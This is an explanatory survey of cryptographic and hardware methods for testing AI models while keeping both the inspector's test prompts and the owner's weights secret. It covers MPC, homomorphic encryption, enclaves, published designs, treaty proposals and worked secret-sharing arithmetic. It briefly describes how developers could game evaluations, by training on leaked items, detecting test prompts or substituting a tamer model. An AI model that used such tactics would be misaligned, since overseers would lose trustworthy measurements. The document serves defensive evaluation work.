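# Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption for inspecting AI models in mutual secrecy

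## Why the inspector and the owner both want secrecy

Secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are cryptographic methods for computing on data without reading it. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from inputs that each keeps secret from the others. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. Cryptographers came up with these ideas in the late 1970s and early 1980s, with voting, card games and database queries in mind. Researchers have since proposed using them to inspect AI models.

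The inspector, which may be a government institute, an auditing firm or an agency of a rival state, brings tests and wants a result it can trust. The owner holds the model and is normally the company that trained it. Each would rather not show the other what it has, but testing ordinarily requires the tests and the model to be in the same place.

### What there is to hide

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. To use the model, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by some of the weights, mixes information between tokens and applies a few simple non-linear functions. The vectors computed at each layer for each token are called activations. After the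 last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The first pass processes the whole prompt at once, which engineers call prefill. The model then generates the answer, with a further pass for each token.

The inspector wants to keep its probes secret, meaning anything it feeds into the model or measures there. Most probes are prompts, but a probe can also be a scoring rule, or a direction in activation space that is supposed to correspond to some concept. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that inspectors need to look at activations as well as answers, because a model's behaviour can change with the setting it runs in. If they are right, inspection would expose more of the owner's model than chat access does.

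A simple case is enough for most purposes. An inspector has 1,000 secret prompts, each with a known right answer, and wants one number: the share that the model answers correctly. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a design for private benchmarks, supply the notation. Let M be the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), w the weights, xᵢ the i-th prompt and lᵢ its right answer. Let zᵢ be 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The score is

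(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀) / 1000.

A model that answers 730 of 1,000 prompts correctly scores 0.73. The prompts and answers belong to the inspector, and the weights belong to the owner. Mutual privacy means that the owner learns nothing about the prompts and answers, and the inspector learns nothing about the weights, beyond this agreed score.

If the prompts leak, the score becomes much less informative. An owner can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next score then measures memorisation. An owner who recognises the prompts could also handle them specially without changing how the model responds to anything else. Some prompts are also sensitive in themselves. For example, a well-informed question about pathogens reveals some of what the asker knows.

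There is decent evidence that test data gets into models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores, more so in larger models. Rajore and colleagues cite an older survey of published evaluations, which found that researchers in 42% of the papers may have leaked test data, about 4.7 million items in all, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through interfaces whose terms did not rule out training on it. The survey measured exposure and did not establish that anyone trained on the items.

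The owner has a simpler fear, that anyone who gets a copy of the weights has the model. The weights took a huge investment to produce, and they may carry capabilities that the owner does not want to spread. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls the general difficulty the copy problem. Once information is shared, no technical limit remains on what the recipient does with it. A court may punish misuse later, but it cannot undo the copying.

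### Who is exposed under the ordinary arrangements

The easiest way to run the test is through the owner's interface. The inspector sends its 1,000 prompts, the owner's servers return 1,000 answers, and the inspector marks them. The weights stay on the owner's servers, but the prompts arrive there in plain text, so the owner can read them.

Contracts help, as do "zero-logging" promises, in which the owner agrees not to record the prompts. These may be enough for many tests. But the inspector has to trust the owner to keep the promise, and Trask and colleagues point out that prompts can accidentally end up in a later training run. Even owners who want to filter out test items have trouble finding them in large amounts of user data. The inspector also has to take the owner's word for which model answered the prompts.

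The owner could instead hand over the weights and let the inspector run the test on its own machines. The owner then never sees a prompt, but the inspector sees the whole model. This works well for open-weight models, which anyone may download. The owner of a proprietary model has to place a lot of trust in the inspector to be honest, mark the answers correctly and keep the file safe. The threats to remote evaluation that Tlaie and Farrell list range from an evaluator carelessly leaving login credentials in an unsecured repository to state-sponsored espionage, so even an honest inspector could still lose the weights.

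Some inspectors do get direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, mostly those with deep ties to the owner. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator, though, who has received a frontier model's weights in the clear in order to protect a benchmark. (Frontier models are the most capable of their day.)

The remaining option is a trusted third party, which receives secrets from both the inspector and the owner, runs the test, and reports the score. This protects each side from the other but exposes both to the third party, which sees everything. Trask and colleagues (2020) call this the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer knows more than anyone it oversees and someone has to oversee it in turn.

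Relying on a neutral third party may be tolerable within one country, where the company, the auditor and the third party are all subject to the same courts. It is much harder between rival states. Tlaie and Farrell observe that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and that governments may treat foreign evaluators as an intrusion on their sovereignty and a cover for spying. They are writing about evaluators who visit a site, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a neutral body that would hold one state's model and another state's tests in the same building. Its staff would be citizens of particular countries, its machines would come from some supplier, and a state that suspected a leak would have no higher court to go to.

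If both sides do trust some third party, cryptography has little to add. The case for it rests on situations where they don't.

### What it means to learn only the output

Cryptographers try to achieve what a trusted third party would, without needing one. NIST, the US standards institute, describes multiparty computation as a way for people who distrust one another to get a result that depends on all their secrets, "as if it were computed by a trusted third party". The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Andrew Yao's 1982 paper *Protocols for Secure Computations*, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without finding out anything else about each other's wealth.

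In one of his solutions, Alice has i million and Bob has j million, where i and j are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Alice has a public key that anyone can use to scramble a number, but only she can unscramble it.

1. Bob picks a large random number x, scrambles it with Alice's key to get k, and sends her k − j + 1.
2. Alice unscrambles ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one she received. The j-th result is Bob's x, but all ten look equally random to her.
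3. She replaces each result by its remainder on division by a random prime, chosen so that the ten remainders stay well apart. She leaves the first i of them alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list and the prime.
4. Bob looks at the j-th entry. If it matches the remainder of his own x, Alice left it alone, so i is at least j. If it does not match, i is smaller. He tells her which.

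Alice learns only the answer, and Bob cannot interpret the other nine entries because he never knew the numbers behind them and cannot tell which ones Alice changed.

If Alice has 6 million and learns that she is at least as rich as Bob, she knows that he has between 1 and 6 million but has no reason to favour any figure in that range. Yao's definition of privacy is roughly that each party learns only what follows from its own input and the result, and cannot feasibly compute anything more. The definition covers only the process, so the result itself can still reveal a secret. If Alice has 1 million and gets the same answer, she knows that Bob has exactly 1 million, even though the protocol has worked perfectly.

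Yao's result extends beyond comparing fortunes. He states that a private protocol exists for any yes-or-no function that a circuit of logic gates can compute, and that for a fixed level of privacy the number of bits exchanged grows at most in proportion to the number of gates. A language model's forward pass can also be written as a circuit of gates, though an enormous one. A private version of the 1,000-prompt test has therefore looked possible in principle for decades, and the difficulty is the amount of computation and communication it would require.

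### The tools

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is the general name for protocols of this kind. The parties exchange random-looking messages to jointly compute a function of their secret inputs, and they learn only its output. In the 1,000-prompt test, the function computes the score. Some protocols add another party, called a dealer or helper, that supplies random numbers or shares the work. This makes the computation more efficient, but each side must then trust the helper not to collude with the other.

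Homomorphic encryption, or HE, allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Given encryptions of 3 and 4, a computer without the key can produce an encryption of their sum, 7, or their product, 12, which only the keyholder can read. The inspector could therefore encrypt its prompts and send them to the owner, who would run the model on them without being able to read them and send back encrypted answers. The inspector would then be able to read all 1,000 answers. For it to learn only the score, the answers would also have to be marked under encryption.

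A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff formalised the idea in 1985. IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof* also requires that an honest prover always succeed with a true statement and that a dishonest one have only a negligible chance of succeeding with a false statement. An owner could first publish a commitment, a short value that binds it to particular weights without revealing them, and later prove that a score came from those weights. NIST notes that such proofs also help to establish that the parties to an MPC behaved correctly.

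An enclave uses hardware to protect both parties' secrets. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) uses the term "Trusted Execution Environment" for a protected computing environment that can also supply evidence that it is trustworthy. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a fingerprint of the software running there with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The inspector and the owner each check the signature, confirm that the software will do only what they agreed, and send in their secrets. Two millionaires could compare their wealth this way, and Trask and colleagues used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both parties must still trust the chip. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantee,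 unless the chip's secrets leak or the software inside has a flaw.

Any security claim for MPC or HE also depends on how the parties are assumed to behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but studies all the data it handles. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false values or quitting partway through. The most efficient MPC systems typically assume semi-honest parties, and Rajore and colleagues acknowledge that the one they use does. Such a system still guards against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a training set, and it may be enough for two companies with a contract, but hardly for rival states.

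### Three demands that are easy to confuse

An inspection can keep both sides' secrets perfectly during the computation and still be a bad one, because the 1,000-prompt test has three separate requirements.

MPC, HE and enclaves directly address only one kind of secrecy, which is hiding the inputs. Nobody should learn the prompts or the weights from the computation itself. Trask and colleagues (2020) call this input privacy and distinguish it from output privacy, which concerns what a recipient can work out from the result.

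The parties can limit what the output reveals by choosing the result carefully. The score can take 1,001 values, so one run reveals less than ten bits of information, but repeated runs reveal more. An inspector who fills all 1,000 places with the same question learns how the model handles that question, and can then do the same with the next. An owner who sees the score can enter a model that answers only chemistry questions and learn roughly how much of the test is chemistry. Encryption doesn't prevent either method, because both use only the score, which the parties agreed to release.

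The chemistry trick works because nothing has yet tied the test to the genuine model. Yao wrote in 1982 that no protocol can stop Alice from "behaving as if she had a different variable value". At most, a protocol can ensure that she cheats in no other way. An owner can enter the weights of a tamer model than the one it sells, and MPC will correctly compute the tamer model's score. Secrecy makes the swap harder to catch because the inspector cannot look at the weights. The inspector needs assurance that the right weights went in and that the computation on them was correct. A commitment with a zero-knowledge proof can tie the score to one fixed set of weights, but it does not show that customers are using that same set. The owner cannot see the prompts, so it cannot tell whether a bad score reflects a bad model or 1,000 badly marked questions.

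## Published designs for mutually private inspection

Researchers have published only a handful of designs in which cryptography protects both the inspector's tests and the owner's model. Two groups wrote software that runs, and the other work consists of frameworks, sketches and policy papers. Most people who compare the techniques for practical use prefer enclaves.

### A secret test that can be used again

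Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, were worried about sellers who know how buyers will test their goods. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran much more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. According to a report they cite, Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, and the German test took 20 minutes. Regulators had the cars and could have caught this with a different test, but any test covers only some driving conditions, and the manufacturers knew which conditions would be tested.

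A short lemma extends this point to AI. For any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs, one can define a model that answers correctly on every test input and incorrectly on all others. A perfect score on a known test therefore guarantees nothing about performance on other inputs. Test scores normally predict performance elsewhere only because the developer did not tune the model to the test.

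Buchsbaum and colleagues prefer that a buyer keep one test secret and reuse it. Writing a new test for every model is expensive, and holding rare, simultaneous exams like the SAT makes sellers wait for the next date. The buyer holds the test T, the seller holds the model M, and an MPC protocol computes the score, Eval(T, M). Because neither side sees the other's input, the seller cannot fit the model to the test, and the buyer cannot copy the model or push down its price by writing a test designed to fail it. A buyer can still set an unreasonably hard test for everybody, and the researchers leave the problem of getting buyers to set honest tests to later work.

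Reuse brings back the problem of leaks through the score, since a seller can submit many versions of a model and compare the results. The proposed remedy is an algorithm called Threshold, which releases only a pass or a fail:

1. It adds up the model's results on the n test items.
2. It adds random noise to the total. The typical size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of models that the test has to serve.
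3. It outputs "pass" if the noisy total clears the agreed bar, and "fail" otherwise.

Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that n items can test on the order of n²/(log n)² models, even if sellers adapt each new model to the earlier results. For a passing bar ρ and a chosen tolerance α, with high probability every model whose true performance is at least ρ + 2α passes and every model at or below ρ − 2α fails. Models in between can pass or fail.

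However, the formula for the size of the test requires about six million items if the buyer accepts that models within 10 percentage points of the bar may pass or fail (α = 0.05) and wants the guarantee to hold with 90% probability. This is a worst-case bound, and a much smaller test might work well in practice, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover a test of 1,000 prompts.

The prototype also did much less than the design. A lender had a model of 32 small decision trees that predicted the return on a loan, and a customer had 48 facts about their finances. Three rented servers ran the model without revealing either side's secret to the other, using a protocol that withstands at most one malicious server. The run took 15.4 seconds, and each server exchanged about 125 megabytes with the others. The prototype produced a loan prediction rather than a test score and left out the Threshold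 step, so the reusable test has only been designed, not built.

### Separating privacy from verification

Trask and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general way to describe such arrangements, which they call structured transparency. Someone first decides who should learn what, when, and what they may do with it, and then looks for tools that enforce the decision. Besides input privacy and output privacy, the framework has three other parts:

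- Input verification establishes that the inputs came from the right source or have the right properties. In the 1,000-prompt test, this means that the weights belong to the model the owner actually sells.
- Output verification establishes that the computation ran correctly, so that 0.73 really is the score of those weights on those prompts.
- Flow governance settles who can change the arrangement. Neither the inspector nor the owner should be able to add a test or swap the model alone.

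They use a letter as an analogy. The envelope provides input privacy, and leaving sensitive details out of the letter provides output privacy. The signature verifies the input, and the wax seal verifies the output. Flow governance is like shipping the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open.

Privacy and verification often conflict. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals everything else on the card, but a date of birth cut out of the card would convince nobody. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs can solve it by letting people prove one fact at a time. The example Trask and colleagues give that is closest to model inspection is credit scoring, where an outside auditor could check an algorithm for fairness without the company publishing it.

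They don't think every case needs all five parts. With household energy data, for instance, they assume that nobody gains from falsifying the readings, so verification is probably unnecessary. Most model inspections would still need it, because the model's owner usually gains from a good score.

Trask and colleagues also compared the main techniques for input privacy. HE needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while MPC needs less computation but many more messages between the parties. Trask and colleagues did not build a system, and they noted in 2020 that general-purpose software was still missing. *Syft 0.5* (2021) then described a software platform for structured transparency, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied that framework to AI governance.

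### TRUCE's five trust arrangements

TRUCE, a private benchmarking platform from Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, is the most complete published system that offers MPC for testing language models. It lets the parties choose among five arrangements, depending on whom they trust. Three are ordinary: testing through the model owner's interface, letting the test's owner run the model (which the researchers suggest for open models), or giving both the model and the test to a trusted third party. The other two, an enclave and MPC, provide mutual privacy.

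Under MPC, the owner's and inspector's machines run the 1,000-prompt test together using EzPC, a Microsoft system. They compute the accuracy formula from the owner's weights w and the inspector's prompts xᵢ and right answers lᵢ. The machines have to compare the model's answers with the right ones inside the protocol, because the model's answers could reveal a lot about it. Rajore and colleagues describe outputting each zᵢ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and then averaging them, but the parties could agree to release only the average to reveal less. With 1,000 prompts, the individual zᵢ values can carry up to 1,000 bits of information, while the average carries fewer than ten.

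The formula suits questions with one correct answer, such as multiple choice. To mark an essay or a piece of advice, the inspector would need a more elaborate procedure, possibly a second language model, and that procedure would also have to run inside the protocol to keep the answers hidden.

The architecture M is the one part of the formula that neither side can keep secret. Rajore and colleagues state that MPC systems such as EzPC assume all participants know it. The machines carry out matching operations on data that neither can read, so both must be given the order and size of the operations. An inspector would therefore learn the number and size of the layers, and from those the number of weights. An owner who regards its architecture as a trade secret may find this unacceptable, even if the weights stay secret.

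An enclave can hide the architecture as well. Trask and colleagues' enclave design also lets each side black out parts of its code. The software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. An inspector can then be fairly confident, without reading the owner's secret code, that it will not leak the prompts.

TRUCE is a working system, with about 5,000 lines of open-source Python code. It runs a test only if the model's owner and the test's owner both agree. Rajore and colleagues tried it on four models, including Llama-2-7B, a Meta language model with seven billion weights. Under MPC, Llama-2-7B took about 12 seconds per test item, compared with 0.05 seconds without protection. All the models and test sets were public, so the trials measured speed without putting any secrets at risk.

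### Checking questions that the owner cannot read

An owner whose model gets a bad score on a secret test will reasonably wonder whether the questions were good. Rajore and colleagues suggest having an auditor check a random sample of them. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones would be less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. So if the auditor checks 100 questions and finds nothing wrong, the owner can be fairly sure that at least 95% of the test is sound without seeing any of it. But the inspector has to show the auditor those 100 questions, which might be too many for some tests.

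The inspector first publishes a commitment to every question. The auditor then picks 100 questions, and the inspector opens the commitments to those. This prevents a dishonest inspector from replacing bad questions once it knows which ones the auditor wants to see.

The inspector could still show the auditor a good test and run a bad one. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose giving the auditor and the owner the same commitments, and requiring a zero-knowledge proof during the run that the test in use is the committed one. This proof is unnecessary in an enclave, because the software inside can open the commitments and use their contents directly. The published experiments do not include these proposed checks.

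This is a good idea for a domestic regulator, which can probably find an auditor that both sides accept. Rival states would have the same difficulty agreeing on an auditor as on any other neutral party, although the auditor would see only a sample of the questions and none of the weights.

### A sketch based on homomorphic encryption

Neither of the two working prototypes uses HE. *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024), a blog post by a self-described beginner in the subject, outlines how an inspector might. ("FHE" stands for fully homomorphic encryption, which supports arbitrary computations.)

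In the simplest version, the inspector encrypts the test set and the model runs on the encrypted data. A more elaborate version also keeps the inspector from learning which questions the model got wrong. The inspector and the owner use a common public key, but each holds only part of the private key, so neither can decrypt anything alone. The owner runs the model to get encrypted answers, and a further encrypted computation compares them with the right answers to calculate the accuracy. The two sides then combine their parts of the key to decrypt only that number.

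The blogger calls this scheme "not practicable". It would need a separate marking circuit for each dataset and a new key for each model, and the inspector would have to re-encrypt the test every time. The blogger also suggests studying a model's biases by removing parts of an encrypted input and seeing how the answer changes. Such methods often need many runs of the model per question, which would multiply an already large amount of computation.

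The proposal gives a plausible outline for mutually private testing with homomorphic encryption, but it has no implementation. Dividing the key is still a useful idea, because it could let the parties release a score without letting the inspector decrypt every answer.

### Access deeper than prompts

All of these designs test a model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell want inspectors to examine its internals as well, and distinguish four levels of access. Black-box access covers only prompts and answers. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next tokens. With "de facto white-box" access, the inspector can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. White-box access is unrestricted.

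Deeper access allows different tests. An inspector can add a steering vector, a direction in activation space that shifts the model's behaviour, for example towards caution, and measure how the answers change. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or the weights, and the inspector can use them to look for hidden triggers that a developer or attacker may have planted. The inspector can also retrain the model slightly and check whether its safeguards survive.

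An owner worried about theft would want to offer something like de facto white-box access. Tlaie and Farrell go through the five parts of structured transparency and list tools that could make this kind of remote access safe. For input privacy, they consider HE, MPC and enclaves, as well as ordinary limits on which queries an interface will answer.

They say that HE would let an evaluator run checks on encrypted weights without seeing them, but that it is "far from being ready to use in modern LLMs". They attach no such warning to MPC, but this is little evidence that MPC is closer to ready, because their example is several companies checking their combined training data for bias, which is a different task from running a large model. They describe each technique in a paragraph and do not work out how an inspector would apply a secret steering vector with either one.

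They consider enclaves the most promising option, but say nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. This was too pessimistic even in early 2025, because Rajore and colleagues had already run Llama-2-7B on a graphics processor in its protected mode in 2024, with a slowdown of about 1%.

### What policy writers conclude

Later writers mostly agree that MPC and HE are too slow, although few of them took measurements. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency must hide the model and the scoring rules from applicants, who could otherwise tailor their proposals to score well, and must show auditors that it used the model it declared. Bicakci excludes both HE and MPC from the near-term design because HE is too slow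 for such models "by several orders of magnitude", and MPC has similar overheads and requires communication that scales badly with model size. Bicakci supports these claims by citing an earlier survey of hardware protection, and reports no new experiment.

Bicakci suggests a compromise in which an enclave runs the language model and MPC or HE handles a small sensitive step, such as adding up scores. This would take far less computation than running the whole model under MPC or HE. But the cryptography would protect only that last step, and the weights and proposals would still depend on the enclave for protection.

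*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that high overheads have restricted MPC and zero-knowledge proofs to a narrow set of uses, and that enclaves have much lower overheads for people willing to trust the hardware manufacturer. The survey gives a slowdown of under 7% for enclaves and about five minutes per token for PUMA, an MPC system running a seven-billion-weight model. MPC can run much faster than PUMA does. TRUCE, which uses a different protocol, had processed whole test items on a model of the same size in about 12 seconds. Both systems are still far slower than enclaves.

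*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is cautious even about enclaves, and calls for large efficiency gains before such techniques could work for frontier systems. At the time, a small language model had been tested in an enclave with mutual privacy. Trask and colleagues later tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which partly addresses the report's concern, though it is one of Google's lighter models.

Beers and Toner (2025) are more optimistic in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. They argue that AI companies can no longer use privacy and security as conclusive excuses for refusing outside researchers. They list MPC and zero-knowledge proofs among the technologies used by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. But the trial they describe that was meant to keep both sides' material secret used an enclave, so I would not count it as evidence for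 MPC. The model, GPT-2, and the test data were also already public, and Beers and Toner acknowledge that the largest models would need significant engineering work.

In a policy paper, "multiparty computation" may refer to either a cryptographic protocol or a piece of hardware. Trask and colleagues, for example, describe two parties who use an enclave to compare secrets as performing "secure multi-party computation", because the enclave gives them the same result as a cryptographic protocol would. The trust involved is very different, since parties using an enclave rely on a chip and its manufacturer.

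### Treaty proposals rely on hardware and people

The case for cryptography looks strongest between rival states, yet no known proposal for verifying an AI treaty relies on MPC or HE.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres. It groups them into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules about advanced hardware.

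*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) deals more directly with secret tests of secret models. Its main suggestion is an enclave that runs only code both countries have approved. It also covers using a data centre that both countries trust, repeating some of the tests to check reported results, and sending inspectors. Scher and Thiergart expect ideas from cryptography to help with various mechanisms, but none of these options for secure evaluation depends on MPC or HE. They consider the enclave approach nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. If the chips have flaws that can't be repaired, a secure version could take several years.

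*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper with several authors from the research organisation RAND, proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips to record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

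Their account of what a treaty has to verify helps explain the choice. States need to know that declared models were trained and used as claimed, and that those models have the required properties, such as an acceptable test result. They also need to check that known data centres are not doing undeclared work and that nobody has a hidden one. MPC or HE could help a country obtain the test result, but neither can show what else a data centre is doing or find one that its owner has concealed. A treaty would need inspectors, sensors or trusted chips for those jobs anyway, so it is natural to use them for the tests too.

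Nuclear arms control has a precedent for a more cryptographic approach. Buchsbaum and colleagues discuss a 2014 proposal by Glaser, Barak and Goldston that uses a zero-knowledge proof to check that an object presented as a nuclear warhead is one, without revealing how it works. If states come to distrust AI chips as much as Scher and Thiergart fear, a comparable scheme for testing models would be worth designing, even if it could handle only a few tests.

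### The designs side by side

Only the first two rows describe cryptographic systems that somebody built.

| Design | Technique | What stays hidden | What the parties learn or must share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchsbaum and colleagues | MPC on three servers | Test from seller, model from buyer | Evaluation procedure; pass or fail | Prototype on a small loan model, without the Threshold step |
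| Rajore and colleagues, MPC option | MPC between owner and inspector | Prompts, right answers, weights | Architecture; test results | Working platform, tried on public models and data |
| Rajore and colleagues, enclave option | Enclave | Prompts, right answers, weights, architecture | Test results | Working platform, tried on public models and data |
| Trask and colleagues (2026) | Enclave | Prompts, weights, parts of each side's code | Approved code; test results | Working system, used on a proprietary model |
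| Trask and colleagues (2020) | Any suitable mix | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Framework |
| *FHE for Open Model Audits* | HE with a divided key | Test from owner, individual answers from inspector | Accuracy | Suggestion |
| Tlaie and Farrell | Enclaves preferred; HE and MPC discussed | Weights and other sensitive inputs | Agreed findings, possibly about internals | Recommendations |
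| Bicakci | Enclave, perhaps with MPC or HE for adding up scores | Model and scoring rules from applicants | Signed record of each evaluation | Proposed architecture |
| Scher and Thiergart | Enclave, trusted data centre or inspectors | Weights and prompts | Test results; proof that the model matches | Policy proposal |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, external devices and people | Models, data and code | Whether a state complies with the agreed rules | Policy proposal |

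## How multiparty computation runs a model neither side can see whole

Rajore and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B under MPC jointly on two machines, one for the owner and one for the inspector. Each machine handled only random-looking pieces of the other side's numbers. A forward pass consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so most of it can be computed with a method for adding and multiplying numbers split into such pieces. The few remaining operations are harder to compute this way and account for much of the overhead.

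### Splitting numbers into shares

The machines do all their arithmetic modulo a fixed number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Real systems often use a large power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, but this example uses 101 because it is easier to follow. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 is 9, and −15 is the same as 86.

Suppose the inspector's probe is a single number, x = 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The inspector picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 62, keeps it, and sends the owner 5 − 62, which is 44 modulo 101. The numbers 62 and 44 are secret shares of 5, because they sum to 106, which is 5 modulo 101. The owner learns nothing about the probe from the 44, since every possible probe would produce 44 for exactly one choice of the random number. The owner splits its weight, w = 7, in the same way, keeping 90 and sending the inspector 18.

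The machines can add two secrets without communicating. Working modulo 101, the inspector adds its shares to get 62 + 18 = 80, and the owner gets 44 + 90 = 33. These sum to 12, which is 5 + 7. Multiplying a secret by a number both sides know also takes no communication, because each machine multiplies its own share. According to *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025), parties to private inference usually hold both activations and weights as shares.

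### Multiplying two secrets

Multiplying x by w is harder because the product (62 + 44) × (18 + 90) includes terms such as 62 × 90, and those two numbers are held on different machines.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. Before the test, the machines obtain shares of a random triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Neither machine knows any of the three numbers. In this example a = 20, b = 30 and c = 95, because 20 × 30 = 600, which leaves a remainder of 95 when divided by the modulus.

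| | Inspector's share | Owner's share | Secret value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe x | 62 | 44 | 5 |
| Weight w | 18 | 90 | 7 |
| a | 71 | 50 | 20 |
| b | 83 | 48 | 30 |
| c | 33 | 62 | 95 |

1. Each machine subtracts its share of a from its share of x. The inspector gets 92 and the owner gets 95. They exchange these numbers and add them to find d = x − a = 86.
2. They do the same with w and b. The inspector gets 36 and the owner 42, so e = w − b = 78.
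3. Each machine takes its share of c, adds d times its share of b, and adds e times its share of a. The inspector also adds d × e. The inspector ends up with 25 and the owner with 10.

The results are shares of 35, which is 5 × 7. The method works because x = a + d and w = b + e, so xw = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de.

Both machines see d and e, but these reveal nothing while a and b stay secret. A d of 86 fits a probe of 5 if a is 20, and a probe of 6 if a is 21. The machines must not reuse a to hide another probe, because subtracting one published difference from the other would give the difference between the two probes.

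In a real run the machines would not reveal the 35 either, because the inspector knows that x is 5 and could divide to find the weight. The machines keep their shares, 25 and 10, as inputs to the next operation, and combine shares only at the end to reveal the agreed score.

### From one product to a layer

A layer multiplies a whole matrix of activations X by a matrix of weights W. The same algebra works if a, b and c are matrices as well. The machines start with shares of random matrices A and B and of their product C, reveal D = X − A and E = W − B, and compute shares of

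XW = C + DB + AE + DE.

Using a matrix triple greatly reduces communication. Multiplying activations for 100 tokens by a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 1.7 billion multiplications. With a separate triple for each multiplication, the machines would have to reveal about 3.4 billion differences. With a matrix triple, they reveal about 17 million, all in a single exchange. Because the weights stay the same for all 1,000 prompts, the machines could also keep B and E and use a fresh A for each prompt.

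*Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses matrix triples of this kind for a transformer's linear layers, which consist of matrix products. Rajore and colleagues used Sigma for their MPC timings.

Real weights are fractions but shares are whole numbers, so Gupta and colleagues multiply every value by 2¹², or 4,096, and round down. The number 1.5 becomes 6,144 and 0.25 becomes 1,024. Multiplying these codes gives 6,291,456, which is 4,096 times too large, so the machines have to divide by 4,096 to get 1,536, the code for 0.375. They have to rescale like this after every matrix product.

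If each machine divides its own share, the result can be wrong. For example, 7 divided by 10 and rounded down is 0, but its shares, 18 and 90, become 1 and 9, which add up to 10. The error occurs because the original shares add up to more than the modulus, 101. Some earlier systems, such as CrypTen, take this shortcut anyway because errors are rare when the modulus is huge. Gupta and colleagues cite later work showing that the shortcut doesn't meet the standard definition of security, and they use a slower, exact method.

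### Why the small steps cost so much

Three other operations appear throughout a language model. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which set how much each token draws on the others. Activation functions such as GeLU shrink negative values towards zero and leave large positive ones almost unchanged. Normalisation divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, which involves a square root.

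A processor working on ordinary data computes softmax and similar functions quickly and spends most of its time on matrix products. Cryptography reverses this pattern, according to Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a survey of 62 systems. Under MPC, a matrix product takes one round of communication, while those functions need many.

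Comparisons are a large part of the problem. To apply an activation function, the machines must determine whether a number is positive, which neither share reveals on its own. Older protocols convert the shares into individual bits and process them over several rounds.

Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, break softmax down into six steps:

1. Find the largest score.
2. Subtract it from every score.
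3. Take the exponential of each result.
4. Add up the exponentials.
5. Find the reciprocal of the sum.
6. Multiply each exponential by that reciprocal.

The machines can do only the subtractions and the sum without communicating. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes 127 comparisons, which the machines can arrange like a knockout tournament. Gupta and colleagues' method takes 14 rounds of communication for a tournament of that size. The machines have to repeat softmax in every layer, although they can handle all the tokens in a layer at once.

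### Splitting a function instead of a number

Sigma and FuseFSS handle these operations with function secret sharing. A dealer, the extra party that supplies randomness, splits a function into two keys, neither of which reveals the function on its own. Each machine applies its key to the same public number, and the two outputs are shares of the function's value at that number.

To get a public number without revealing a secret activation x, the machines add a random mask r that neither of them knows and reveal only x + r. If x is 5 and r is 60, they reveal 65.

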